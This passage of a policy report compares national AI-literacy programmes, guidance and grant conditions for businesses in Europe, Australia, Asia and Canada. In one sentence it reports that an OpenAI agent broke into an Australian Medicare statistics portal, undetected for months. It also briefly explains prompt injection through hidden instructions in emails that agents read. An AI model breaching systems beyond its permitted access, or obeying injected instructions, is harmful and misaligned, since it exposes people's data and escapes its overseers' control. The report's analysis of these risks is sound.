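Warnings about breaking the law are clearly more common than warnings about harming people. This is partly because the law is new and complicated, and firms reasonably want to know what it requires. The two kinds of warning also overlap, since a clerk who uploads customers' health records has both exposed the customers and very probably broken privacy law. But they lead readers to do different things. A manager who reads "This system may be high-risk under the Act" will consult a lawyer, while an employee who reads "take the names out before you paste" knows how to handle the next document.

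### Germany's regulator and its AI trainers

In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecoms and energy networks, also advises firms on the AI Act. On its page about the AI literacy duty, which reflects the July amendment, it tells organisations to give staff a general understanding of AI, consider their own role as provider or deployer, consider the risks of each system in the setting where they use it, and keep up with developments. They don't need to appoint an AI officer, buy certificates or follow a standard course.

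The regulator suggests three steps:

1. Find out who in the organisation uses AI, which systems they use, what for, and with what risks and opportunities.
2. Design measures that suit those people, the systems and the setting.
3. Keep records, evaluate the measures and update them.

The first step is useful because an employer that sincerely asked who used which tools would discover some that no manager chose. The New South Wales authority might have learned of ChatGPT use this way before the upload. The step works only if staff can answer without fear of punishment, a condition the regulator does not discuss.

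The suggested content is vaguer. It has three stages: a basic understanding of AI, the specific system and its legal classification, and training for particular roles. The first stage covers "terms and history", types of AI, and general opportunities and risks, perhaps through role play. Putting risk in the first stage is sensible, but the regulator names none of the three everyday risks and gives no example of a rule for staff. It is much more specific about records, which should show the type, content and length of the training and who took part. It also warns that a lack of AI literacy may count as a breach of a firm's duty of care, especially if harm results.

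Mittelstand-Digital is a federal network of centres that helps small and medium-sized businesses. About 100 AI trainers offer free workshops, demonstrations, roadshows and AI readiness checks, often with examples from the firm's own sector. Their stated aim is to help firms see the opportunities and challenges of AI and put specific applications into practice. A trainer who knows how a joinery firm prepares its quotations can explain what a wrong measurement would cost, which a general course cannot, but as at the hubs, each trainer decides whether to do so.

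### France, Finland and Estonia

The same EU duty applies to firms under national programmes with very different aims. France launched "Osez l'IA" ("Dare to use AI") in July 2025 with €200 million and a network of business ambassadors. Its headline targets are for adoption by 2030: every large company, 80% of small and medium-sized ones and half of the very smallest. A firm would count towards these targets even if nobody there checked what its chatbot wrote. The targets include no training obligation, but each new adopter also becomes a deployer, and Article 4 obliges it to train its staff.

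Finland's best-known contribution, Elements of AI, is much older. The University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor launched the free online course for the general public in 2018, and the Finnish government later backed its translation into the EU's other languages. The first five of the original course's six chapters explain what AI is and how it works, including probability and neural networks. The last covers AI's effects on society, including bias, faked images and video, privacy and jobs.

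The course's treatment of privacy is dated. It focuses on what companies can infer about people from their data, because in 2018 ordinary workers had no chatbot to paste data into. However, its probability exercises give learners some idea why a system can be wrong, and that knowledge will stay useful longer than advice about any particular product.

| Question | Article 4 | German regulator's page | Elements of AI (2018 version) |
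|---|---|---|---|
| Does it name the risk? | No, only "risks" and "harm" | No, firms must work out the risks themselves | Fakes, yes; privacy, but not leaks by staff |
| Is there a usable instruction? | No | On keeping records, not on using AI | No, it teaches concepts |
| Does the caution come first? | Left to the firm | In the first of three stages | In the last chapter, but learners have no work data to expose |
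| Is anything required? | Yes, some measures | It explains a binding duty; its suggestions are optional | No |
| Does it cover agents? | Yes, as AI systems, but not separately | Only in the same general way | No |

Estonia started with schools. Its AI Leap programme, which began in September 2025, gives upper secondary pupils AI tools, supplied under agreements with technology companies, and trains teachers. A teacher can see whether a pupil has thought about an answer or merely copied it, which is an advantage over courses that people take alone. Other programmes rely on learners' own reports, if they check at all.

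### Plainer warnings for schools

European officials write more directly about the three risks when the subject is education. In September, the Commission's education department published *Friend or foe?* (2026), on generative AI in teaching. Its summary lists academic integrity, "cognitive overreliance" and data privacy among the risks. These three correspond closely to misuse, overreliance and data leakage. On overreliance, the Commission reports that in experiments, students who used AI to extend their own understanding learned more, while those who took its output at face value could learn less. It says the 2025 round of PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds, confirmed this pattern.

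This is more useful than telling people that AI makes mistakes, because a student or trainee accountant can accept an accurate answer and still learn nothing. The material for businesses has no equivalent, although firms also need staff who can do the work when the tool is wrong.

Interest in teaching the public is growing. In November 2026 Euronews reported that the *EU plans to deliver 'AI literacy' certificates to students* (2026). Two weeks later the Council approved conclusions on giving people of all ages the skills to engage "critically and responsibly" with AI (Council of the EU, *Equipping Europeans for the age of AI*, 2026). Council conclusions are political statements with no legal force. A certificate could do more if students had to show that they can spot an invented source and know what to leave out of a prompt, but one that only recorded attendance would repeat the weakness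 of Article 4.

### A higher floor, or more paperwork?

The argument for the legal duty is that it reaches employers who would never have looked for a playbook. A firm with three employees has the same basic duty as a bank, and the duty also covers contractors like the temporary worker in New South Wales. The German regulator's warning about duty of care adds an incentive to train staff that grows with the potential harm, because an employer who trained nobody will find it hard to defend itself after a serious leak. The duty also creates demand for good courses. KI-Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomed the decision to keep Article 4, though KI-Campus offers free AI courses and so has an interest in people needing them.

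The Commission itself supplied much of the opposing argument when it called the original duty "unspecified" and argued that it was ineffective. If a duty has no set content, organisations have an incentive to do whatever is easiest to prove. Suppose two accountancy practices each train their staff for an hour. One shows a recorded lecture on the history of AI and the legal definition of a deployer. The other goes through the tools its staff already use, agrees a list of client information that must stay out of them, and decides who checks a letter before it goes out. Both can file a record of the type, content and length of the training and who attended. An inspector could see from the records that the second practice's training was better, but would have little basis for saying that the first had broken the law.

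Each argument holds for a different kind of firm. If an employer would otherwise have done nothing, even a dull lecture helps, since it may prompt someone to ask whether they are allowed to use a free chatbot. But an employer who already planned to train people could end up spending time on legal categories and attendance records instead of client data. Small firms are more likely to be in the first group, which is a reason to keep the duty, but they are also the least able to afford a lawyer to interpret it.

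Deleting the AI literacy duty, as the Commission wanted, would have removed the minimum requirement along with the paperwork. A less drastic remedy is now available through the examples that the Commission must publish. One example could be a single page for an office with eight staff that lists what must never be entered into a chatbot, sets out who checks what, bans imitating real people and names someone to ask when in doubt. Firms that copy official examples to be on the safe side would then be copying safety content. The Board's recommendations could make the same four items a common objective, without guaranteeing "any specific level of AI literacy" for anyone.

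## What do programmes in Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India say?

Australia proposed binding rules on AI in 2024, dropped them in 2025 and announced different ones in 2026. Its advice to firms stayed voluntary. The industry department began with ten "guardrails". A year later the National AI Centre, the part of the department that helps firms adopt AI, cut them to six "practices". In January 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate published a separate guide for small businesses, which contains most of the advice that an individual user could follow.

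### Ten guardrails become six practices

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* on 5 September 2024. According to *Introduction to the standard*, it focused on organisations that use AI because they outnumbered developers and most needed guidance. *The 10 guardrails* uses 116 numbered clauses to set out what these organisations should do.

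The National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) replaced the standard on 21 October 2025 and comes in two versions. Foundations, for beginners, has 30 short actions, 13 of them marked for getting started. The longer version has 74 clauses, is for governance professionals and technical experts, and extends to companies that build AI.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources said it made the change because industry wanted "clearer, simpler and more actionable advice". In the consultation, technical experts and firms already advanced in AI valued the old standard as a framework for checking their own procedures, but most other businesses, especially smaller ones, wanted something easier to use. Firms also asked for more help with buying AI systems and marking AI-generated content. A survey in August 2025 had found that smaller organisations were struggling with the more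 demanding practices.

The table shows where each guardrail went.

| Guardrail (2024) | New place (2025) | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability, strategy and training | Practice 1, Decide who is accountable | Largely intact |
| 2. Risk management | Practice 3, Measure and manage risks | Longer version drops the warning about over-reliance |
| 3. Data governance, privacy and cyber security | Practice 5, Test and monitor | Loses its own heading; gains a clause on detecting leaks |
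| 4. Testing and monitoring | Practice 5, Test and monitor | Less detail on what counts as passing a test |
| 5. Human control | Practice 6, Maintain human control; named owners go to practice 1 | Gains clauses on retiring a system |
| 6. Telling people about AI use | Practice 4, Share essential information | Advice on labels and watermarks moves to a separate guide |
| 7. Letting people challenge AI decisions | Practice 2, Understand impacts and plan accordingly | Merged with guardrail 10 |
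| 8. Openness between suppliers and customers | Practice 4, Share essential information; division of duties goes to practice 1 | More duties for developers |
| 9. Record-keeping | Practice 4, as a register of AI systems | Test records go to practice 5 |
| 10. Consulting the people affected, and fairness | Practice 2, Understand impacts and plan accordingly | Merged with guardrail 7 |

The Centre states that it integrated all the old practices into the longer version. Most of them are there, but some of the advice around them is missing. In the guardrails, the department called people's over-reliance on AI output "a key risk" and warned that it could change as users became more familiar with a system. The warning is useful because people tend to stop checking a tool that has been right for months. The longer version, which is for governance professionals, doesn't mention over-reliance by name,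 although Foundations, which is for beginners, does so twice.

The advice on weighing risks also changed. The department had told firms not to let AI's potential benefits lead them to overlook its harms. The Centre now asks firms to assess "the consequence of not deploying the AI system" alongside each risk. This has some merit, since a firm that rejects a good tool may be keeping a worse process. But a manager who already wants the tool will easily list the drawbacks of doing without it, and the department's warning was a check on that.

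Firms had asked for more help with buying AI but lost some of what they had. The department had put notes for buyers under seven of the guardrails, on matters such as who monitors the system and what to write into the contract. The Centre cut the notes but kept several of their points as clauses. Foundations gives buyers one easy-to-follow instruction, which is to ask the supplier for proof of proper testing.

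Privacy no longer appears in any of the six headings, so an owner who read only those would not learn that AI puts confidential information at risk. The only heading with the word "information" in it, "Share essential information", is about telling people when a business uses AI.

The Centre published a conversion table for firms whose procedures followed the old standard, but it contains mistakes. It matches the old clause on what suppliers should disclose to clause 4.5.2, which does not exist; the material is under 4.3. Several other entries also point to clauses that don't exist, and one page of the longer version still has a template placeholder instead of a title. Compliance officers can match clauses by subject instead, but the mistakes suggest that the Centre finished the simplification in a hurry.

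### A clinic starts with Foundations

Suppose the receptionist at a physiotherapy clinic with six staff uses a free chatbot to draft letters to patients' doctors. The owner opens Foundations to find out what to do.

The first two actions are to appoint a senior person to oversee AI and to write an AI policy that advises staff on the risks. The Centre offers a template for the policy. The owner should then assess whom the clinic's AI could affect, set up a way for people to complain, screen each use for risk, list every AI system in a register and tell patients about the AI. The remaining actions are testing, monitoring and human oversight. The Centre also wants firms to document every activity they carry out, which is a lot of paperwork for a six-person clinic with one chatbot.

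The register could be the most useful of these actions. The Centre wants it to include AI that the owner might overlook because it is inside other software, such as a booking system. The register would list the receptionist's chatbot only if the owner asked the staff what they use.

Foundations is weak on data leakage. None of its 30 actions sets out what staff may type into an AI tool. The closest is to extend existing data and security practices to AI, and the example given is "protecting AI models that learned from sensitive data". The clinic's risk is that staff will type a patient's medical history into a chat window, and it has no model to protect. The Centre notes that Foundations does not replace a firm's arrangements for data, privacy and cyber security, which "should already be in place". Big companies will have them, but a six-person clinic may have little more than a password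 policy.

The longer version does better, although the clinic is unlikely to read it. The Centre asks whether the system takes in confidential or personal information and treats a "yes" as a sign of higher risk, even for a chatbot that only confirms customers' contact details. It also tells firms to monitor AI systems for leaks. Another part lists existing laws that could apply to each kind of harm, including the right to sue over serious invasions of privacy, which took effect in June 2025.

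Foundations covers overreliance in more detail. It says firms should consider whether their AI encourages it, explain the system's limits to prevent it, and match human oversight to the stakes, which could mean "mandatory human review for high-stakes decisions". A colleague could check whether the clinic followed that last instruction. But Foundations lists the training that would teach the receptionist when the chatbot tends to fail as a "next step".

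Misuse comes up as something to consider when a firm lists a system's possible uses. The longer version gives examples, such as deepfakes that impersonate someone and chatbots that write malware, but these describe what general-purpose AI makes possible, and there is no rule against misuse by staff.

Unlike the American and British public courses, Foundations covers AI agents. In the introduction, the Centre tells owners that agents can give them a competitive edge. One of the first actions it asks owners to take is to create points where a person can pause, override or shut down an AI system, which is good advice for anyone connecting an agent to a mailbox. The Centre lists risk processes designed for agents under the next steps.

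The clinic can get help beyond documents. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Spread the benefits* describes standalone support for smaller firms, such as consultations and training, through the AI Adopt Program. The National AI Centre has also set up a phone line for questions about AI, and the safety part of its website has a page on managing unapproved AI use, which is the clinic's problem. These services matter because many firms already use AI. Saadeldin's *AI adoption insights* (2026) put adoption among small and medium-sized organisations at 44% in February 2026.

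### The small-business security guide

Digital Policy Alert's *Australian Cyber Security Centre published guidance on managing cyber security risks* dates the security guide to 14 January 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and an association of small-business organisations, for owners and staff who use online AI tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot. It covers the risks of data leaks, unreliable or manipulated output, and weaknesses in the supply chain.

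On data leaks, the agencies warn, as Singapore's do, that an AI company may train its models on what customers type, and add that this can depend on the type of subscription. They give five instructions:

1. Find out what sensitive information the business holds, and secure it.
2. Check how the AI company handles data.
3. Write a policy that clearly defines what staff can't upload.
4. Train staff, and remind them.
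5. Remove, anonymise or change personal details so that nobody can link them to an individual.

The receptionist needs the fifth, which is stricter than "take out the name". That matters in health care because the details of an unusual injury could identify a patient in a small town. The third is clearer than the matching line in Foundations because it tells the owner what the policy has to settle. The agencies give customer, staff and financial records as examples of sensitive data but don't provide a ready-made list.

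They also recommend encryption, but the glossary's example, encrypting customer data before uploading it to an AI tool, would not work. A chatbot cannot summarise a letter that it cannot decrypt, and giving it the key would expose the data again. Encryption protects files in storage and on their way to the AI company, but it does not stop the company from reading what users ask its tool to work on.

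The second risk combines AI making things up with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in what looks like an ordinary request to make the AI reveal information or give unsafe answers. The agencies tell owners to have staff verify output, keep a person involved in high-stakes decisions, choose regularly updated tools, watch for unusual behaviour and review AI processes on a schedule. Most of this advice is no more specific than the American course. The checklist at the end is better because it has owners confirm that they know "where and how to fact-check". For the clinic, that could mean comparing each letter with the patient's notes.

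Prompt injection deserves more space than it gets. The glossary's definition covers malicious instructions that a user types, but not those in a stranger's email that an agent reads. The agencies don't mention agents, even though prompt injection is a greater risk to a small firm whose agent reads its email than to one with a chatbot.

The third risk is that a business depends on its suppliers' security. The agencies advise owners to look into an AI company's reputation, its terms on who owns and stores data, and how it would notify customers of a breach. Their example doesn't illustrate this risk very well. An education business lost the records of tens of thousands of students, parents and staff in 2024 after a hacker exploited a flaw for which a fix was already available. The case strongly supports installing updates, but the agencies don't say that AI played any part.

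The agencies recommend that businesses with a chatbot on their website collect only the data it needs and have a qualified person review its answers about legal, medical or financial matters before anyone acts on them. A clinic could hardly review answers that a chatbot gives instantly at night, so in practice the recommendation means not letting the chatbot answer medical questions.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence for small business*, in the PDF on the New Zealand agency's website, names a course that owners can give their staff, "Safe AI for Small Business". The current Australian web page mentions only that the small-business association offers resources.

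Foundations covers how an organisation can run AI responsibly, and the security guide covers what could go wrong with the tools, so the two fit together quite well. The security guide lists the National AI Centre's guidance as further reading. Foundations came out three months before the guide and could not mention it, so an owner who starts with Foundations is not directed to the guide's clearer advice.

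| Question | Ten guardrails (2024) | Foundations (2025) | Security guide (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it name the risk? | Overreliance, yes; leakage only as privacy and security in general | Overreliance and misuse, briefly; not leakage by staff | Leakage and false output, yes; not misuse by staff |
| Is there a usable instruction? | Mostly for managers | Human review of high-stakes decisions | Remove personal details; define what staff can't upload |
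| Does the caution come first? | Yes, accountability and risk come before testing and use | Policy comes first, user training later | Yes, owners should understand the risks before adopting AI |
| Is anything required? | No | No | No |
| Does it cover agents? | Not by name | Yes, briefly | No |

### The missing mandatory rules

The ten guardrails partly served to prepare firms for a law. Around the time the department published them, it proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. The first nine closely matched the voluntary ones, but the tenth would have required organisations to prove their compliance through a formal assessment, whereas the voluntary version asked them to consult the people affected. The department told firms that the standard showed what future legislation might look like, which gave them a practical reason to follow it even though nobody enforced it.

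White & Case's *Australia launches new AI guidance* found it "somewhat surprising" that the six practices replaced the guardrails after only a year, and noted that the government had not suggested a mandatory version of the new text. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, had argued in an interim report that mandatory rules would discourage innovation.

The Australian government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan* reported that the government would not go ahead with the mandatory guardrails and would rely on existing law, including privacy and consumer protection. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, called this "a major reversal". Firms that had followed the guardrails to prepare for the law no longer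 had that reason to do so. The Plan's safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, lists the six practices among its measures to promote responsible use.

Seven months later the government changed course again. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory Australian AI Standards on 15 July 2026, with legislation to follow early in 2027. The main commitments concern copyright and the energy and water that data centres use. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* confirms that a new office in the department will coordinate the work.

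The government then widened its plans after an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal in June, a breach it learned of only in September. On 10 November it announced an AI safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. According to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, companies that develop the most advanced models would have to strengthen security, allow independent evaluation and report incidents. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that a government review suggested a new offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their AI from doing harm.

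None of this would change much at the clinic, because the planned duties fall on AI developers and data centre operators. The abandoned guardrails would not have covered a receptionist's chatbot either, unless the government had counted it as high-risk. The Attorney-General's Department lists two other government priorities that could affect the clinic more, further reform of privacy law and AI safety at work. Ministers are discussing AI safety at work with employers and unions.

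The government sets stricter requirements for itself and its suppliers. White & Case notes that a separate AI plan for the Australian Public Service requires contractors to tell agencies when they use AI to deliver a service and to accept responsibility for it. In June the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) added a section on agents to the technical standard for government AI. It requires that authorised staff be able to monitor an agent in real time and stop it. As in Singapore, the detailed advice on agents is for organisations with security teams, while Foundations gives small firms a line or two.

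### Canada, Japan, South Korea and India

The other four countries promote AI at work under quite different laws. Those laws set out who has a duty, but the five-part test depends on the wording of courses and playbooks, so the laws alone aren't enough to judge how good the programmes' safety content is.

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended. It would have applied mainly to companies responsible for high-impact systems. Even if it had passed, a shop would have had to consult privacy law about pasting customer records into a chatbot.

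Japan passed a law to promote AI in May 2025. Under the law, businesses should cooperate with the government's AI policy, but they face no fines if they don't. The AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries first issued in April 2024, give more practical advice. The guidelines are voluntary. In a separate part for firms that only use AI, the ministries warn against entering personal information inappropriately. Australia's Foundations has no such warning about data leakage for ordinary business users.

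South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies that offer generative AI products must tell users that they are dealing with AI and label its output, and stricter duties apply to systems with a high impact on people's lives or rights. An office that uses someone else's chatbot has no such obligations, whereas Article 4 of the EU AI Act would require it to take steps to ensure its staff are sufficiently AI-literate.

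India's main contribution is training. In March 2024 its government approved the IndiaAI Mission, which funds computing power and skills. In November 2025 the Mission launched YUVA AI for All, a free introductory course of about four and a half hours. Its announced topics include using AI tools safely and responsibly. The American text-message course takes little more than an hour, so the Indian one has far more time to explain what information not to enter into a chatbot and to let learners practise this.

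## Do grants, tax breaks and free AI tools come with safety conditions?

Some do. Singapore subsidises an AI chatbot for customer service only if the company selling it promises to brief each buyer on the risks, and Malaysia requires young people to pass a course on AI security before it gives them free tools. Other schemes have rules about nationality, age or tax status but none about safety.

A government that pays for AI can set safety conditions at three points. Before firms apply, officials can approve certain tools and fund only those. Experts then assess each tool once for thousands of small firms, but they don't check what staff type into it. When a firm applies, officials can require it to have an AI policy, a security declaration or a training certificate. This reaches the people who will use the tool, but an owner can easily copy a policy from the internet. After the purchase,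 officials can check what the firm did and withhold the money if it broke the terms. These checks show the most about how people actually use AI, but they take officials the most work.

### What Singapore tests before it approves a tool

The ten-person renovation firm that followed Singapore's playbook might now want a chatbot to answer customers' questions. Until September 2026, it would have applied for the Productivity Solutions Grant. On 30 September, the government merged that grant and two others into one called EDGE. Under EDGE, each company can claim up to S$100,000 a year from Enterprise Singapore, the agency that helps local companies grow, including up to S$30,000 for simpler digital tools. Where a list of approved vendors exists, the firm has to choose from it.

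IMDA, which also co-wrote the playbook, runs the approvals. Its *Eligibility criteria* sets general tests that are mostly commercial. At least five small firms must have used the tool for six months and report a productivity gain of at least 15%, or 20% in the building sector. Five must also be satisfied with its price, its quality and the vendor's service. The vendor needs sound finances and a help desk that opens on weekdays. CSA's *EDGE Cybersecurity Solutions* describes the approved products as "market-proven, cost-effective and supported by reliable vendors", where "reliable" refers to the vendor and not the software's answers. Five satisfied customers are weak evidence that those answers are reliable, since an owner can be satisfied with a chatbot for months before noticing that it invents warranty terms.

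The safety tests are in separate checklists for each type of product. The table compares three of them, from IMDA's *Chatbots for Customer Engagement*, *Marketing and Sales Content Generation* and *Gen-AI Digital Training System*.

| What IMDA asks of the vendor | Customer chatbots | Marketing tools | Staff training tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief each buyer on the risks before the sale | Required | Required | Not asked |
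| Meet data protection rules, if the tool handles personal data | Required | Required | Required |
| Pass an outside security test, if the tool handles personal data | Required | Required | Required |
| Let the owner limit topics and pass some queries to a person | Required | Not asked | Not asked |
| Cite sources for factual answers | Preferred | Not asked | Not asked |
| Guard against copying protected work | Not asked | Preferred | Not asked |
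| Test the AI with Project Moonshot, a Singaporean toolkit | Preferred | Preferred | Not asked |

The security requirements are the strictest. A qualified outside tester must have examined the product within the past year, and the vendor must submit the findings with evidence of fixes or a plan for them. A vendor can skip this by answering that its chatbot handles no personal data, but few should be able to, because IMDA also requires the chatbot to keep customers' conversation histories and track sales leads. The test must cover a standard list of common flaws in web applications. The organisation that publishes this list has a separate one for AI models, headed by prompt injection, which IMDA does not mention. Vendors also need a basic cyber security certificate by their first annual review.

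Accuracy gets much less attention. Source citations are optional, and so is testing with Project Moonshot. A vendor that uses Moonshot has to run three benchmarks, which cover hateful content, stereotyped answers and bias in a set of census records. A chatbot could do well on all three and still quote the renovation firm's customers the wrong price. IMDA does require vendors to build in two useful controls, which let the owner restrict replies to information on the firm's website and send certain questions to a member of staff, but the owner can leave them switched off.

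IMDA also excludes from this category any chatbot that does not use generative AI. An older scripted chatbot can only repeat replies that the firm wrote, so it is clumsy but cannot invent a refund policy. Vendors of chatbots that act as online sales assistants must show that the chatbot can complete a purchase and recommend extra products. These abilities make it a limited AI agent, but IMDA does not require a person to confirm unusual orders.

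The staff training tools stand out because their vendors need not brief the buyer or test the AI's accuracy. These tools turn a firm's written procedures into lessons, so a mistake about scaffolding would reach every new worker at the renovation firm. The published checklist also has a numbering error, and a vendor that followed its instructions literally would skip the question on data protection law, though the application portal may well have the right order.

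### The compulsory briefing

The briefing stands out among these conditions because it gives safety information to buyers who never looked for it. The vendor must give it before the sale, online or in person. IMDA lists accuracy, bias, reliability, toxicity, copyright infringement and privacy as examples of the risks to cover, along with ways to reduce them. The buyer must acknowledge the risks before getting the product, and the vendor must send IMDA its briefing material and the quotation or contract that records the acknowledgement.

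This does well on the order and obligation parts of the five-part test, and it mentions overreliance and data leakage at least in outline. It doesn't cover misuse, an omission that matters most for the marketing tools. IMDA doesn't ask the vendors of those tools about fake customer reviews, imitations of real people, or whether someone approves a post before the tool publishes it.

However, the vendor gives the briefing and wants the sale. Under an older IMDA letter to vendors, approval lasted one year, and a vendor that wanted another needed at least five sales under the grant by the tenth month and no unresolved complaints. In the letter, IMDA told vendors to promote their products fairly, but it listed "Drive Productivity Solutions Grant (PSG) Adoption Numbers" first among good practices. A salesperson who explains the risks so well that the owner decides to wait loses a sale that would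 count towards renewal. A short video made by IMDA would remove the temptation to play down the risks, and vendors could add a few minutes on their own product's settings.

### Grants in other countries

Japan's condition applies to the firm seeking the subsidy. The government helps small firms buy software through a programme that it renamed for 2026 to include AI, and which also uses a list of registered tools. In the 2025 round, a firm had to make a declaration under a scheme called SECURITY ACTION before it could receive money. For the lowest level, one star, the firm pledges to keep its software up to date, use antivirus protection, strengthen passwords, review its sharing settings and learn about new threats. The declaration is free, and the agency that runs the scheme does not certify that firms keep their pledges.

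The five pledges have some value because they are short and specific, and an owner who has never thought about sharing settings at least has to read about them. But they are old and were written for ordinary office computers, so a firm could keep all five while its staff pasted customer records into a chatbot. A sixth pledge on what staff may enter into AI tools would add almost no burden for applicants.

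Firms spend South Korea's AI vouchers with companies from a registered pool, so any safety requirement for joining the pool would apply to every voucher purchase. Canada's C$200 million Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative works through regional agencies, which sign an agreement for each project and generally expect businesses to repay the money. These agreements let the agencies write precautions to suit a particular hospital supplier or farm, which a list of approved suppliers can't do, but they take far more staff time per firm. Britain's Flexible AI Upskilling Fund, a 2024 pilot, paid up to half the cost of AI training for small firms in business services, to a limit of £10,000. Safety conditions are especially simple to attach to training, because the ministry can refuse to fund a course that doesn't cover the handling of confidential data.

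### A tax deduction without a safety test

Safety conditions are hardest to attach to tax breaks. Singapore lets firms deduct four times their AI spending, on up to S$50,000 of spending a year, for the 2027 and 2028 tax years. Firms don't need to apply separately, according to Singapore Budget's *Harnessing AI As A Strategic Advantage*. The general conditions in *Enterprise Innovation Scheme (EIS)*, a guide from the tax authority, IRAS, are that the business operates in Singapore and spent the money in the relevant period.

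The sums are large for a small firm. Spending S$50,000 produces a deduction of S$200,000, which saves S$34,000 at the full company tax rate of 17%. An ordinary deduction would save S$8,500. A firm can also claim the tax break on something bought with a grant, but only on the part it paid for itself. If the renovation firm qualified for both schemes and bought a S$20,000 chatbot with a 50% grant, it would pay S$10,000 and could deduct S$40,000. That would save up to S$6,800 in tax, reducing the chatbot's cost to as little as S$3,200. Small companies often pay less than the full rate, so the real saving would probably be lower.

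There is a decent case for leaving safety conditions out of the tax deduction. Tax officers have no particular skill at judging chatbots, and a sole trader can claim the deduction without filling in a grant form. Restricting the deduction to tools on IMDA's list would let tax officers rely on IMDA's judgement, but it would exclude custom-built systems and many good general tools. A lighter condition would be a declaration on the tax return that the firm has an AI policy for its staff. The government had a recent opportunity to add one. The Ministry of Finance's *Summary of Responses to Public Consultation* (2026) shows that the ministry took comments on the tax bill in June and that the scheme was among the main subjects raised. The bill had its first reading in September.

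### Six months of premium AI

Singapore's offer to individuals began on 16 September. Citizens aged 18 and over who attend one of more than 200 courses, run by about 30 training providers, can choose a free six-month subscription to ChatGPT Plus, Google AI Pro, Manus AI, Microsoft 365 Personal or a bundle of six tools from the telecoms company Singtel (Tan, 2026, *Singapore launches over 200 AI courses, new skills centre*).

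The training condition is loose. Official descriptions differ on whether a learner has to complete the course, attend it or merely enrol, and none mentions a test. *SkillsFuture AI Subscription*, from Nanyang Polytechnic, one of the providers, lists eligible courses on prompting, content creation, data analytics and AI agents. No course title mentions safety, although the lessons may cover it. Learners also don't have to choose a subscription to the tool their course used. Someone could spend a day learning Microsoft's Copilot, including where to find its privacy settings, and then choose Manus, an AI agent.

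The larger problem is that people may use these subscriptions for work. The acting manpower minister, Jasmin Lau, told reporters that the government wanted people to try their new skills "on real tasks". At work, those tasks involve customers, and because the account belongs to the employee, the employer cannot recover the chat history when the employee leaves. In July, CSA and IMDA published a joint advisory with a rule against sharing workplace information without authorisation. The ideal time to show it to people is when they redeem a subscription.

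Officials also have no stated plans to check whether the free subscriptions cause problems. In May a member of parliament asked how the government would judge the scheme. The Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Complimentary Subscription to Premium AI Tools* (2026) lists take-up, patterns of use, continued use after the free period and, possibly, surveys of users' confidence. Someone who pasted payroll files into a chatbot every day would count as a success on the first three measures. The workforce agency already has a 12-question online quiz that assesses people's AI readiness and recommends courses. Adding two questions on confidential data, and requiring people to pass before they get the subscription, would make the quiz a safety condition.

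### Malaysia's six courses and Estonia's school licences

Malaysia has attached something close to a safety condition to free AI tools. Its AI for the People programme is meant to give 100,000 young people three months of free access, according to RinggitPlus' *Govt To Give 100,000 Young Malaysians Free AI Access*. Registration opened on 31 August 2026. Participants have to pass six courses first, according to RinggitPlus' *AI For The People Now Offers Four Tools*. Two are on security (CyberSAFE for the People and AI Security), and one is on AI agents. In July the government had planned to require five courses, so it made the condition stricter before handing out any tools.

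This is the right order, because people get the warning before the tool and cannot skip it. How much they learn depends on the tests. Learners on the American text-message course could answer its quizzes correctly without learning much. Six courses is also a lot of time to spend for three months of software, which could put off the casual users who most need the lessons.

Estonia's AI Leap programme relies less on what users remember. Its agreement with OpenAI provides ChatGPT Edu, a version for schools and universities, and the first group was about 20,000 pupils, mostly aged 16 and 17. By default, OpenAI does not train its models on conversations in that version. It has generally reserved the right to do so with consumer plans such as ChatGPT Plus, which Singapore gives away, unless the user opts out. OpenAI's ordinary terms set a minimum age of 13 and require a parent's permission under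 18, so a scheme for schools has to decide how to handle parental consent. Singapore avoids this by admitting only adults.

A government negotiating a school licence for a whole year group can ask for data terms that no individual subscriber could get. The licence protects even pupils who ignored the privacy lesson. It doesn't prevent copied homework or make it acceptable to upload a classmate's medical note.

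### What the conditions cost

| Scheme | Safety condition | Who has to act | Cost to the firm or user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's approved chatbots and marketing tools | Risk briefing; security test if the tool handles personal data | Vendor, with the buyer's acknowledgement | Time for the briefing, plus any testing costs in the price |
| Singapore's AI tax deduction | None among the general conditions | Nobody | None |
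| Singapore's free subscriptions | An eligible course, with no set test | Learner | Time on one course |
| Malaysia's free tools | Passes in six courses, two of them on security | Learner | Time on six courses |
| Japan's software subsidy (2025 round) | Security pledge | Applicant | A free declaration |
| Estonia's school chatbot | Data terms in the licence | AI company | None for the pupil |

The grant's rules about money burden the renovation firm more than its rules about safety. Enterprise Singapore pays EDGE grants as reimbursements, so the firm must pay the full price of the chatbot upfront and claim part of it back once the project is complete. It also can't switch vendors after applying. If the owner learns during setup that the chatbot keeps customers' floor plans on terms the firm can't accept, Enterprise Singapore requires the firm to end the project and apply again, which gives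 it a strong reason to keep the chatbot anyway. Letting firms switch vendors because of security or privacy problems would fix that.

Enterprise Singapore could check how a firm uses AI when the firm claims reimbursement. The firm already has to show that it finished the work and paid the bill, so the agency could also ask for its AI policy and a screenshot showing which questions the chatbot passes to a person.

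## Does safety advice change how people use AI?

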